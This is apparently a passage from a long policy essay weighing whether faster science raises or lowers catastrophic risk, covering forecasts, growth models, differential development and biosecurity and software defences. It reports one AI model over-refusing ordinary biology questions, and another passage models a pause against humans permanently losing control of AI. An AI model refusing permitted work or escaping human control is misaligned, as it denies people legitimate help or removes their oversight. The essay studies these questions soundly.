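- He raises the superforecasters' 4% to 4.16% and the experts' 10.25% to 14.62%, because an engineered pandemic cannot happen in a world that has already gone extinct, and he assumes that it would not happen in one that AI had transformed. The experts' figure rises much more because experts thought both outcomes more likely.
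- He looks for a sudden rise in risk that fits the forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and places it in 2037 or 2038.
- He assumes that a pandemic in the 1–10% range kills 2% of people on average, and that a larger one short of extinction kills 20%.

The time of perils then raises each person's annual risk of death by 0.0021 percentage points on the superforecasters' figures and by 0.0385 on the experts'. Clancy compares this with covid-19, which killed about 0.1% of the world's population in 2021. The superforecasters' figure is equivalent to an extra year of deaths like 2021's from covid-19 every 48 years, and the experts' figure to one every two and a half years.

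Both figures are far below the break-even. In the second model, a dollar spent on science does 69 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year, if there is no time of perils. With the superforecasters' figure, the multiple falls to 68, and with the experts' figure, to 48. Clancy therefore concludes that science is well worth its risks, as long as the worst outcome is a large number of deaths from which civilisation recovers.

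According to Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the expert figure comes from only 14 participants who counted as biosecurity experts, eight of them graduate students. The organisers had also recruited some experts for their interest in existential risk, so the group may not represent the field.

### Why extinction can reverse the verdict

Extinction would also remove the future beyond the break, so the comparison must now include that future. Bringing the time of perils forward by a year adds one more year in which humanity could go extinct. Whether faster science is worth this added risk depends on the annual risk of extinction and on the value of the future, which Clancy measures in years of the whole world's present welfare.

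| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Annual risk of extinction in the time of perils | 0.00016% | 0.023% |
| Value of the future above which pausing is better, simpler model | about 91,000 years | 472 years |
| The same, second model | about 19,000 years | 95 years |

The experts' estimate of extinction risk is more than 140 times the superforecasters'. A risk of that size can outweigh the benefits of science because the benefits are modest after Clancy discounts them. In the second model, using the experts' figures, a year of science is worth about eight days of everyone's present welfare. A 0.023% chance of losing the future outweighs that benefit if the future is worth more than about 95 years of everyone's present welfare.

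Many people would value humanity's future at more than a century of present welfare. Clancy also expresses the threshold as a discount rate, assuming a constant population and income growth of 1% a year. Anyone who discounts future welfare by less than 1.4% a year should prefer the pause on the expert figures, but the rate would have to be below about 0.05% on the superforecasters' figures. US government guidance from 2023 recommended a discount rate of 1.1% for the most distant effects.

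The extinction forecasts are also the weakest part of the evidence. Williams explains that the organisers kept the extinction question out of the main tournament because they feared that debating it would spread dangerous ideas. Participants answered it in separate surveys without giving reasons. Only seven biosecurity experts completed the final survey, so the verdict may depend on their answers.

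Clancy prefers the superforecasters' estimates, partly because the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts tended to expect less risk of extinction. He also suspects that pessimists are more likely to become experts on catastrophe. The third of participants who worried most about AI gave a 0.14% chance of a natural catastrophe, such as an asteroid strike, killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, while the least worried third gave 0.01%. AI has little to do with asteroids, so the gap suggests a general difference in temperament. It does not show which group is right. Clancy adds that forecasters are penalized for excessive optimism in tournaments, while academics may face no penalty for excessive pessimism in their work.

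He then puts the chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk at about 6%, the product of three estimates. He gives the experts a 25% chance of being right about the danger. If they are right, he gives a 50% chance that new discoveries are still needed to bring the danger about, and a 50% chance that faster science would not shorten the period of danger.

Clancy acknowledges that even a 6% chance of being wrong can outweigh the benefits of faster science if the loss is large enough. He does not complete that calculation because he distrusts models that extrapolate so far beyond experience. Leaving aside the cases in which speed makes extinction less likely, the 6% chance would outweigh the benefits if the future were worth more than about 2,000 years of present welfare. His preference for faster science therefore also depends on his refusal to extrapolate.

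Clancy recommends pursuing faster science and protection against new dangers as separate goals, with separate policies. Separating them is reasonable if governments can reduce the risks without slowing research in general. He makes an exception for unusually risky work such as gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more transmissible or deadly. He does not expect better science to solve the problem by itself. A programme that advanced science by a year would have to cut the annual extinction risk by about 2% to make up for the extra year of danger, and he estimates that the cut would be 0.26%.

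### What has changed since 2022

The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the participants badly underestimated progress in AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given 8.6%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. Participants overestimated progress in climate technology. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

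Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the 38 questions with known answers. Individual forecasters in both groups did worse than if they had assumed nothing would change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-run risk. The results so far give little reason to trust either group's extinction forecasts over the other's, which weakens Clancy's case for the superforecasters.

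Faster AI progress also affects the 2% discount. If the annual chance of a radical break is 5% instead of 2%, a benefit 74 years away keeps 2% of its weight, while a danger 15 years away keeps 46%. The break-even in Clancy's simpler model then falls from 0.15% to about 0.014%. That is below the experts' figure for added deaths, so on their forecasts pausing would be better even if extinction were impossible. But AI might help discoveries reach people sooner. If the benefits arrived after 30 years instead of 74, the break-even would be about 0.09%, and faster science would again be worth its risks on both groups' figures.

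Academic science and AI companies have also become less separate. OpenAI's systems run laboratory experiments and write mathematical papers, so decisions about how fast to develop AI affect how fast science advances.

Pethokoukis made that connection in 2025, when he wrote that "slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk of all." He acknowledges that the economist Chad Jones is more cautious about risking extinction for growth. His argument no longer depends only on benefits such as longer lives and higher incomes. Following a paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, he also argues that speed can make people safer by shortening the time they spend in danger.

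## The view that faster progress lowers the total risk

Clancy's break-even weighs the benefits of faster science against the extra danger it brings. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), the economist Philip Trammell and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner doubt that there is usually such a trade-off. They accept that new technology can make the next few decades more dangerous, but argue that faster progress across the board tends to lower the chance that an existential catastrophe ever happens.

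### Moving faster through the same dangers

In their simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, *A*. Any level includes some dangerous abilities, such as engineering pathogens, and some protective ones, such as developing vaccines quickly. The hazard rate at that level, δ(*A*), is the net effect of these abilities.

Adding up the hazard rate over all future years gives the total hazard, *X*, and the probability that humanity never suffers an existential catastrophe is

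*S* = exp(−*X*)

A total hazard of 0.5 gives a 61% chance of survival, and a total of 1 gives 37%. If the total is infinite, the chance is zero. Long-term survival therefore requires the hazard rate to fall towards zero fast enough that the total stays finite.

Each level of technology adds its hazard rate multiplied by the time spent there, so the total can also be written as

*X* = ∫ δ(*A*) / *Ȧ* d*A*

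where *Ȧ* is the speed of progress at level *A*. Because speed is in the denominator, doubling it halves the hazard that every level contributes.

This holds even when the next level is more dangerous than the present one. Suppose, for illustration, that the world faces 20 years at an annual hazard rate of 0.1% and another 20 at 0.4%, and is safe after that. It has a 90% chance of surviving. At double speed it has a 95% chance, but it reaches the dangerous stage ten years sooner. After 20 years, the fast world has a 5% chance of having been destroyed, compared with 2% for the slow one. Anyone who cares only about the next 27 years should prefer the slow path, and people living through the rise in danger might reasonably blame the speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner likewise note in their 2025 conference slides that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology.

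If the total hazard is infinite, catastrophe is certain, and a temporary burst of progress does not change that. A permanent acceleration can sometimes make the total finite, which gives the world a chance of avoiding catastrophe.

### Why stopping is fatal in this model

If technology stops permanently, the yearly risk of extinction stays where it is, and even a low constant risk makes extinction almost certain eventually. At 0.1% a year, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving a century and a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years, but almost no chance of surviving ten thousand.

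Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate might be much lower than it is today, but people would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs and dirty industrialisation of the twentieth century again. If that happened often enough, one of the repeats would presumably end in catastrophe. Aschenbrenner writes in *The Risks of Stagnation*, a popular version of the argument, that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety."

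This conclusion depends on looking very far ahead. A reader in the online discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* asked what happens if the risk is low now but will peak very high, as it might with advanced AI. If stopping leaves a hazard rate of 0.01% a year, while continuing means a 50% chance of catastrophe within a few decades and perfect safety afterwards, stopping gives better odds of surviving to any date between the end of those decades and about 6,900 years from now. Continuing is better only for people who care about what happens after that. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves point out that if catastrophe is certain eventually, acceleration can bring it closer.

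### How wealth could buy safety

The argument so far gives no reason to expect more advanced technology to be safer. If the hazard rate has risen with technology until now, the simple model leaves us with only what Trammell and Aschenbrenner call a "blind hope" that the trend will reverse.

Their second model provides a reason. They propose an existential risk Kuznets curve, shaped like the environmental Kuznets curve, the idea that pollution rises as a country develops and falls once its people are rich enough to care more about clean air than extra goods.

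Technology determines the most that people could consume, *A*. A planner lets them consume a fraction *x* of it and gives up the rest for safety, by banning dangerous production methods or paying for services such as pandemic detection. The hazard rate is

δ = *c* · *A*^α · *x*^β

where *c* is a constant. In the paper's main simulation α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people consume everything they can, the hazard rate doubles. If they keep consumption where it was, *x* falls by half, *x*² falls to a quarter, and the hazard rate halves. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is always larger than α, so a society that is willing to forgo the gains from new technology can always use them to become safer.

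A poor society at first gives up no consumption for safety, because extra consumption matters a great deal to its people. As they get richer, each extra unit of consumption adds less to their welfare, and the future they would lose in a catastrophe becomes more valuable, so eventually it makes sense to give up some consumption for safety. The prospect of faster growth has a similar effect even before the growth arrives, because people have more to lose. The argument holds even if the planner cares little about distant generations, and at any ordinary discount rate.

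The outcome depends heavily on γ, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. When γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption always adds the same amount of welfare. The hazard rate then falls too slowly to keep the cumulative hazard finite, so catastrophe is certain eventually. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is greater than 1. The simulation uses 1.5, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner take as a central estimate from macroeconomics.

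The simulation begins in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. The hazard rate reaches about 0.1% a year by 2024, peaks at just under 0.2% around the middle of this century, and then declines. The chance of survival from 2024 onwards is about 65%. A sudden jump in 2024 to the technology of 2034 would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

The 65% is an illustration, not a forecast. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set the present hazard rate to match a well-known figure from the economist Nicholas Stern, and chose the date of the peak partly to make the graph clear. The gain from speed is small, but it would matter greatly to someone who values a very long future.

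Safety also becomes extremely expensive. With these values, potential consumption grows by 2% a year forever, but actual consumption grows by only 0.8% a year in the long run, so the share of potential consumption that people are allowed to consume halves about every 58 years. Both growth and safety spending have to continue. If technology grows only as a power of time, the exponent must be greater than five, or the total hazard is infinite.

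### When discovery itself is the danger

The argument changes if the risk comes from making each advance, which is called transition risk. Chad Jones has modelled technological development as Russian roulette, in which each advance is a pull of the trigger with a fixed chance of disaster. In this model, pulling the trigger faster doesn't change the total risk, and only stopping reduces it, because that avoids the remaining pulls.

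Trammell and Aschenbrenner generalise this by making the hazard rate proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. At double speed the world spends half as long on each discovery, so what matters is whether the hazard rate doubles too:

- If ζ is 1, it does, and each discovery carries the same risk at any speed. This is Jones's case.
- If ζ is less than 1, discoveries are less risky when people make them quickly, and speed lowers the total.
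- If ζ is greater than 1, haste makes each discovery riskier, perhaps because scientists have less time to check their work, and speed raises the total.

Nobody has measured ζ. It probably differs between fields, and the same discovery can carry both kinds of risk. Bostrom's urn suggests transition risk, since the danger seems to come from drawing a ball, but a technology like his "easy nukes" would keep threatening cities every year after its invention.

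Faster progress looks safer when policy responds well to it. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, faster progress leads the planner to spend more on safety, and for ordinary values of γ this more than offsets the added risk from speed once safety spending has begun. Before then, faster progress still raises total risk if ζ is above 1. In the simulation, safety spending does not begin until the middle of the century.

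The offset also relies on one safety measure protecting against many experiments at once. Monitoring sewage for new viruses does this and costs the same however many laboratories are at work, whereas each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their formula exaggerates the savings from shared measures, and they do not offer it as a thorough study of transition risk.

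### A worked example

To see how the two kinds of risk combine, suppose the world faces an annual hazard of 0.5% for 100 years, after which new technology makes it safe. During that time, scientists must carry out ten experiments, each with a 5% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. These invented risks are much higher than most estimates, which makes the differences easier to see.

| Speed of progress | Chance of surviving the annual hazard | Chance of surviving the experiments | Chance of surviving both |
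|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61% | 60% | 36% |
| Doubled, experiments no riskier | 78% | 60% | 47% |
| Doubled, each experiment twice as risky | 78% | 35% | 27% |
| Halved, each experiment half as risky | 37% | 78% | 29% |

Doubling the speed cuts the dangerous period to 50 years. If hurrying doesn't make the experiments riskier, the overall chance of survival rises from 36% to 47%. If haste doubles the risk of each experiment, the chance of survival falls to 27%. The two effects cancel when haste raises the risk of each experiment from 5% to about 7.3%, so a fairly modest loss of care is enough to make faster progress more dangerous overall.

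The last row shows that slowing down can be just as harmful. When the risk of each experiment is proportional to speed, the safest speed in this example is very close to the original. But if the annual hazard were 0.1% instead of 0.5%, the safest speed would be a little under half the original.

### The safest speed

Trammell and Aschenbrenner emphasise this balance more in the December 2025 version of their paper. They claim in the abstract that the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk "is typically positive and may easily be high." Below that rate, faster progress both raises consumption and lowers risk.

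A passage reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy*, an essay on a business website, explains why faster growth may reduce total risk only up to some speed. If the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, faster growth increases transition risk, and beyond that speed the increase outweighs the reduction in state risk. But the safest rate stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that stagnation is safe only if present technology poses no state risk. They say earlier studies had assumed that it poses none.

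This claim is more useful than the general case for speed in the 2024 draft because it allows for going too fast, but it doesn't settle whether the world should speed up. A positive growth rate could be far slower than the present one, and "may easily be high" describes what is possible in the model. Settling the question would require estimates of how dangerous present technology is and how much riskier haste makes the next discoveries.

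### When safety keeps its own timetable

The models so far assume that protection either advances with the rest of technology or responds to it through policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which protection depends only on time. Its hazard rate is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that falls as 1/(1 + *t*)², where *t* is time. This factor could stand for treaties or inspection systems that take a fixed number of years to build.

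If technology grows as the square root of 1 + *t*, the total hazard is 2 in the model's units and the chance of survival is about 14%. If it grows as the 0.75 power of 1 + *t*, the total hazard is 4 and the chance is under 2%. If it grows in proportion to 1 + *t* or faster, the total hazard is infinite and the chance of survival is zero, because each dangerous technology arrives before the safeguards that would have made it tolerable.

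Real safeguards probably fall between these extremes, since faster research speeds up vaccines more than treaties or laws. The result also assumes that everything that affects risk speeds up equally, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that choosing which technologies to speed up may do more good.

Time can also be valuable because researchers use it to learn. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in advanced AI development. The pause adds months of danger from existing systems and does not by itself reduce the danger of building stronger ones later. It lowers the total risk only if safety research done during those months reduces future danger by more than the pause adds.

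In Gan's scenario, developing AI at full speed for 18 months carries a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of it. A 12-month pause at the start, with computing power moved from making AI more capable to making it safer, cuts that chance to 15%. A pause that begins in the last month or so increases the risk, because the existing AI is already dangerous and little development remains for the pause to make safer. If safety research achieves nothing, any pause is harmful.

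Gan takes the main inputs from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and notes that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. The numbers are therefore weak evidence about the actual risk. They are still useful for identifying what somebody who favours a pause has to show, and for explaining how a pause can help even when present technology is dangerous.

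### Is this a time of perils?

The case for speed is strongest if the present danger is temporary. The philosopher David Thorstad objects that people who believe in such a "time of perils" have mostly asserted it without giving strong reasons. If the danger instead persisted, with a hazard rate of 0.5% a year forever, preventing one catastrophe would gain humanity only about 200 more years on average. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad argues that people overestimate the value of preventing extinction partly because they neglect this background risk.

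Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that the idea has been defended surprisingly little given its importance, and offer the Kuznets curve as a defence. Thorstad had already examined an earlier draft of their argument. According to a summary of his paper "High Risk, Low Reward", he considered it the best case for a time of perils but doubted several of its assumptions. He doubted that consumption drives existential risk, because the most worrying dangers plausibly come from the growth of technology. He also questioned whether putting more labour into safety would be enough to control these dangers.

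Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in a footnote that their current model withstands the criticism. They answer Thorstad's first point well, because the new hazard rate depends directly on the level of technology and can still fall as people grow richer.

His second point is harder to dismiss, because they do assume that safety measures can always overcome the added danger as long as people are willing to forgo the gains. They argue that if this were false, only the collapse of consumption could prevent catastrophe, and the speed of progress would make no difference to long-term survival. That gives someone concerned with the very long term a reason to plan as if the assumption is true, but it is not evidence for the assumption. The time of perils therefore remains a hypothesis, though one with a coherent economic explanation.

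### Governments that do not behave like the planner

Finally, Thorstad doubts whether real societies would do what is best for them even if they could. The planner in the model weighs every danger correctly and acts for everyone. Actual governments compete with one another, and a rich country that fears conquest may spend its wealth on more dangerous weapons. In the 2019 online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a critic of the earlier draft argued that fear of falling behind can motivate such spending no matter how much people consume. The United States and the Soviet Union grew richer during the 1950s and 1960s while building far larger nuclear arsenals.

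*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In the model, when the market is large enough, the firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on the size of the market.

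Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that bad policy can weaken or overturn their result, but maintain that the failure would have to be severe and last long enough to outweigh the benefits of speed. They call for more research on how policy goes wrong. Their statement of the condition is fair, but nobody has shown that such failures are rare. They also cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments do far too little about existential risk even by the standards of people who discount the future in the usual way.

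Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument is a poor basis for opposing regulation, because in their model technology lowers risk largely by leading society to regulate dangerous technology severely at an earlier date. They say they are not arguing against such rules, and they support measures against particular risks that barely slow general progress. Pethokoukis, who cites the paper in *Faster, Please!*, also contrasts a general slowdown with targeted regulation. But the policies he lists include quicker permits for AI infrastructure and better security at AI companies, which would require people to give up very little consumption for safety.

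## The view that protective technology should come first

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result assumes that everything affecting risk speeds up together. Supporters of differential technological development would instead speed up protective technologies and delay dangerous ones. Bostrom named this idea in *Existential Risks* (2002).

Bostrom thought the world probably cannot prevent the development of a technology with large commercial potential. An imperfect ban is good enough for some technologies. The ozone layer, for example, can survive a few factories that break the rules. But Bostrom also worried about microscopic machines that could copy themselves in the wild, where a single violation could be fatal. Governments and funders have more influence over how fast each technology develops than over whether it is developed at all, so they may be able to influence which comes first.

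### Order and speed

Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in 10 years and the protection against it in 15, and each unprotected year has a 2% chance of catastrophe. The risk over the five-year gap is then about 9.6%. Doubling the speed of all research halves the gap and cuts the risk to 4.9%. If funders instead move money between fields so that the protection arrives in year 11 and the dangerous technology in year 12, the gap disappears even though research as a whole goes no faster.

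This reasoning holds even if people eventually build everything they can. *Differential technological development*, an online introduction to the idea, quotes Bostrom's point in *Superintelligence* (2014) that it also matters when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what context.

Deciding which technologies should come first requires predictions, and informed people make very different ones. In 2002 Bostrom wanted superintelligence to arrive early, because it could advise on policy and shorten the dangerous period after harmful nanotechnology appears and before defences exist. He thought humanity would have to face superintelligence's own dangers eventually. Nielsen thinks superintelligence is likely to produce new recipes for ruin.

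### What counts as protection

Protective technologies work at different stages of a disaster. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) distinguishes prevention, response and resilience. Code locks on nuclear warheads prevent a thief or rogue officer from setting off the weapon. Outbreak monitoring and rapid vaccines are responses that stop harm that has already begun from spreading worldwide. Food stores and backup power provide resilience by limiting the damage when prevention and response have failed.

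A society can also replace a dangerous technology with a safer one. *Differential technology development* (2022), by Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues, uses low-emission energy as its main precedent. Governments subsidised solar and wind power while they were still expensive, which made it easier to give up coal later. Coal had been in use for centuries by then, and Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that changing the relative timing of technologies can still help after a harmful one has spread widely. For this to work, somebody must identify the harm in time and be able to change how fast the technologies develop. They find that both are sometimes possible, and they present the approach as one way to find policies, rather than a replacement for wider regulation.

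### Defensive accelerationism

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has turned the idea into a broader political programme called d/acc, short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". In *d/acc* (2025), he proposes building technologies that make defence easier than attack without giving more power to central authorities.

He illustrates this with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. A day after scientists sequence the virus, people's pocket air testers can already detect it. Any modern medical facility will be able to make a vaccine within weeks. Most people do nothing special at first, because filtered indoor air already slows the spread. About 60% of them later wear masks when their testers beep and stay at home when infected, and the outbreak dies away without compulsion.

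Partial measures can be enough because an epidemic shrinks once each case causes, on average, fewer than one new case. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others and filtration halves that to 1.5, masks and staying at home need to prevent only a little over a third of the remaining infections.

Buterin gives two reasons for rejecting a general slowdown. Technology and economic growth have done people enormous good, so delay does harm. And unless somebody controls the whole world, whoever finds deniable ways to keep advancing will get ahead. He accepts that restraint has worked in some cases, including nuclear non-proliferation so far, but doesn't think it can work forever. He also opposes Bostrom's kind of central surveillance, because the central authority is often a source of risk itself.

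The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from AI safety researchers, who said that good defences might take decades to build, while AGI could be three years away and superintelligence another three. In response, he first suggests making people legally liable for harm done with AI. Liability could also extend to the owners of equipment that an AI system hacks while causing a disaster, which would give them a strong reason to secure their equipment.

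If that were not enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed an authorisation every week. The signatures would cover every device at once, so nobody could exempt a favoured company. Buterin opposes slowing technology in general but would accept this emergency limit on AI. The proposal is in some tension with his distrust of central power, since any one of the three bodies could stop most large-scale AI by refusing to sign.

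### Useful and harmful knowledge

Long before Bostrom named the idea, the mathematician John von Neumann argued against its central assumption. In his 1955 *Fortune* essay "Can We Survive Technology?", he wrote that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together everywhere that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs". He had worked on nuclear weapons and early computers, and bomb designers and weather forecasters used the same machines.

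Nielsen makes the more general claim that any sufficiently deep understanding of nature is dual-use. Some gene therapies use modified viruses to carry genes into a patient's cells, so their designers need to understand how a virus avoids the immune system. That knowledge could also help someone make a disease worse. Quantum mechanics likewise contributed to semiconductors, modern molecular biology and nuclear weapons, and it is hard to see how physicists could have had only the benefits.

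Nielsen therefore has little faith in safeguards built into the tools. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, trained its biological AI model Evo 2 on about 128,000 genomes, leaving out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. The model performs very badly when asked for viruses that infect humans. But the institute released both the model and the training code, and Nielsen thinks further training could easily undo the precaution. Gene-therapy developers would have a commercial reason to do this.

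Neither argument rules out a temporary separation. Von Neumann himself thought that attempts to keep military science apart from open science worked for perhaps five years, and that a division between useful and harmful subjects would disappear within a decade. Five years is enough if the protection takes three to build. But faster research shortens the lead. If AI made discovery ten times as fast, five years might become six months, and technology could advance faster than safety, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's counterexample.

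Finished products are also easier to sort into protective and dangerous than the knowledge behind them. Research on how viruses travel through the air might help an attacker, but an air filter cannot infect anyone. This suggests focusing more on what people build and install than on which parts of nature they study.

Nielsen's best example is fire. Societies made buildings safer, with less flammable materials, alarms, inspections and fire codes, instead of making matches safe. The United States spent more than $300 billion on fire safety in 2014, or about 1.7% of its GDP. Nielsen thinks people could protect buildings against disease in a similar way if biological disasters became common or severe enough. He repeats a half-joking observation, which he attributes to the researcher Carl Shulman, that a high-containment laboratory costs only a few times as much per square foot as ordinary San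 Francisco property.

Fire safety measures work without anyone predicting who will start a fire or why. Clean indoor air would similarly protect against many airborne diseases that no one has foreseen, which would partly avoid the difficulty of judging research in advance. But fire codes developed over centuries, often after disasters such as the 1911 Triangle factory fire in New York, which killed 146 people, and a society can't learn this way from a disaster it doesn't survive.

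### What decides whether defence keeps pace

Defence can cost far more than attack because an attacker can choose any target left undefended. If it costs $10,000 to attack a water plant and $50,000 to protect one, a country with 10,000 plants must spend $500 million to protect them all. Defence becomes much cheaper when one measure protects every plant, as when a software company fixes a program they all use.

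Protective technology helps only once it reaches people. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a serious flaw in Windows. Two months later the WannaCry attack used that flaw to disable some 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted a third of England's hospital trusts. Vaccines take even longer to reach people. Moderna designed its covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of any covid vaccine by the end of 2021.

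More investment by both sides can favour first the attacker and then the defender. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe describe this pattern in their 2019 paper "How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?" A simple model shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each find any given flaw with probability *p*. Defenders fix what they find, so attackers can use only the flaws that they alone have found, on average

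100 · *p* · (1 − *p*)

If only a fraction *q* of computers receive each fix, the average number of flaws that attackers can use on a given computer rises to

100 · *p* · (1 − *pq*)

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if every computer gets the fixes | Usable flaws if 90% get each fix |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 |
| 50% | 25 | 28 |
| 90% | 9 | 17 |
| 99% | 1 | 11 |

When attackers and defenders search software only a little, they mostly find different flaws, so better tools help attackers. Thorough searching by both sides helps defenders, because they find the same flaws as attackers and can fix them. But this advantage is much smaller if even a tenth of computers miss each fix. The model also leaves out the new flaws that programmers add whenever they write more code, and it assumes both sides have equal tools.

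Funding for defence depends on who suffers from an attack. Nielsen observes that companies willingly invest in safety when customers notice failures immediately. Airline deaths per passenger have fallen roughly fiftyfold in 50 years, partly because crashes are disastrous for business. Markets do much worse at providing safety when the harm appears slowly or falls on outsiders, as with asbestos and air pollution. A company whose product helped somebody start a pandemic would suffer only a tiny part of the harm, so protection against pandemics needs public money or legal requirements.

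### Software: a head start for defenders

AI has already made it cheap to look for software flaws. The US defence research agency DARPA ended a two-year competition for automated security systems in August 2025. In the final, the systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The average cost was about $152 per task, far less than a human expert would charge for similar work.

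Attackers can use such tools too, so some AI companies have given defenders access first. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release and offered it to about 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and the Linux Foundation, so they could look for security flaws in their own software and in other widely used software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. It said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

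This applies differential development by controlling who receives a tool and when. The bottleneck is repairing the flaws. At the time of the announcement, more than 99% of the flaws Anthropic had found were still unpatched. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and they have to check each report, write a repair and make sure it breaks nothing else. Publishing the repair then shows attackers where the flaw was, so computers are easier to attack until they install it.

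A head start of a few months may therefore protect a web browser that updates itself overnight but do little for a hospital scanner running ten-year-old software. The model above supports long-run optimism about software, provided that repair and installation speed up as much as discovery.

### Biology: layers, screening and money

Defence is harder in biology because a pathogen copies itself at no cost to the attacker, while each person has to be protected individually. At $10 a dose, giving everyone on Earth two doses of a new vaccine would cost about $160 billion, excluding delivery.

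In August 2026, RAND (2026), an American policy research institute, published a strategy of nine measures against the worst AI-enabled biological attacks, those at least ten times the scale of covid-19. Steph Guerra, its lead author, explains that people can get around any single measure, so the strategy places obstacles along an attacker's whole route. Hindustan Times lists the strategy's main layers as restricting access, screening precursors, detecting misuse, and deterrence and response.

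Layered measures can stop most attempts even when each one is weak. If each of nine measures independently stopped 30% of attempts, only about 4% would get past them all. In practice, the measures are not independent. A team skilled enough to evade one is probably better than average at evading others, and a state laboratory might need neither commercial AI nor an outside DNA supplier. Layering should therefore work best against amateurs and small groups, who are also most likely to gain from AI's help.

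Screening of DNA orders is among the most developed of these layers. Suppliers compare each order with dangerous sequences and check that the customer is legitimate. Companies in the industry's main voluntary screening group have claimed to hold about 80% of the world's commercial gene-synthesis capacity, but an attacker can look for a supplier in the remaining 20%. Membership also does not guarantee that a company will catch a dangerous order. In a 2023 test by MIT researchers, 36 of 38 companies shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus.

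AI also makes the comparison harder, since it can design sequences that do not closely resemble known threats. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers reported that AI-redesigned versions of known toxins had got past screening software. They worked with the software's makers on a correction, which caught on average 97% of the versions most likely to work. The correction went out as a software update, but it reached only suppliers who already screened.

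The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have signed an open letter asking the United States to make screening and record-keeping mandatory, including for manufacturers of DNA-making machines. Hindustan Times reported in autumn 2026 that Congress had not yet passed such a law. Screening is cheap and well understood, but it still has gaps that legislation could narrow.

AI companies are also trying to give medical researchers more access than attackers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at first blocked many ordinary biology questions, which showed that crude safeguards slow down defenders too. In August 2026 Anthropic said it had cut these mistaken refusals by about 85%, and in September it began giving vetted scientists wider access. OpenAI has a similar programme for developers of pandemic defences.

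Governments have begun to fund biological defence directly. The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab, which Hindustan Times describes as the first of its kind, will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. It is part of a £165 million national initiative. In the United States, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense has made AI its sixteenth technology priority, according to the Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority*. It calls for investment in disease surveillance, medical treatments, better DNA screening and ways to trace an attack to its source, which could help deter states and organised groups.

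Even if the British lab receives its full funding, the total will be little more than a thousandth of what the United States spent on fire safety in 2014. The lab is only part of a country's biological defence, but the comparison gives some idea of how far spending would have to rise to protect buildings from disease as thoroughly as from fire. The lab's two stated aims are to speed up medical research, including work on vaccines, and to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon, neither of which would make the air in schools, offices or hospitals cleaner.

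## The view that discovery should be slowed, and whether that can be done

Delaying a dangerous technology can also allow protection against it to be developed first. Hardly anyone proposes slowing all discovery, which Bostrom thought hopeless. People who favour slowing usually mean a particular line of research, such as experiments that make viruses more transmissible, or the development of more capable AI. Their case depends on what people would do with the extra time and whether enough of them would hold back.

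### What waiting can teach

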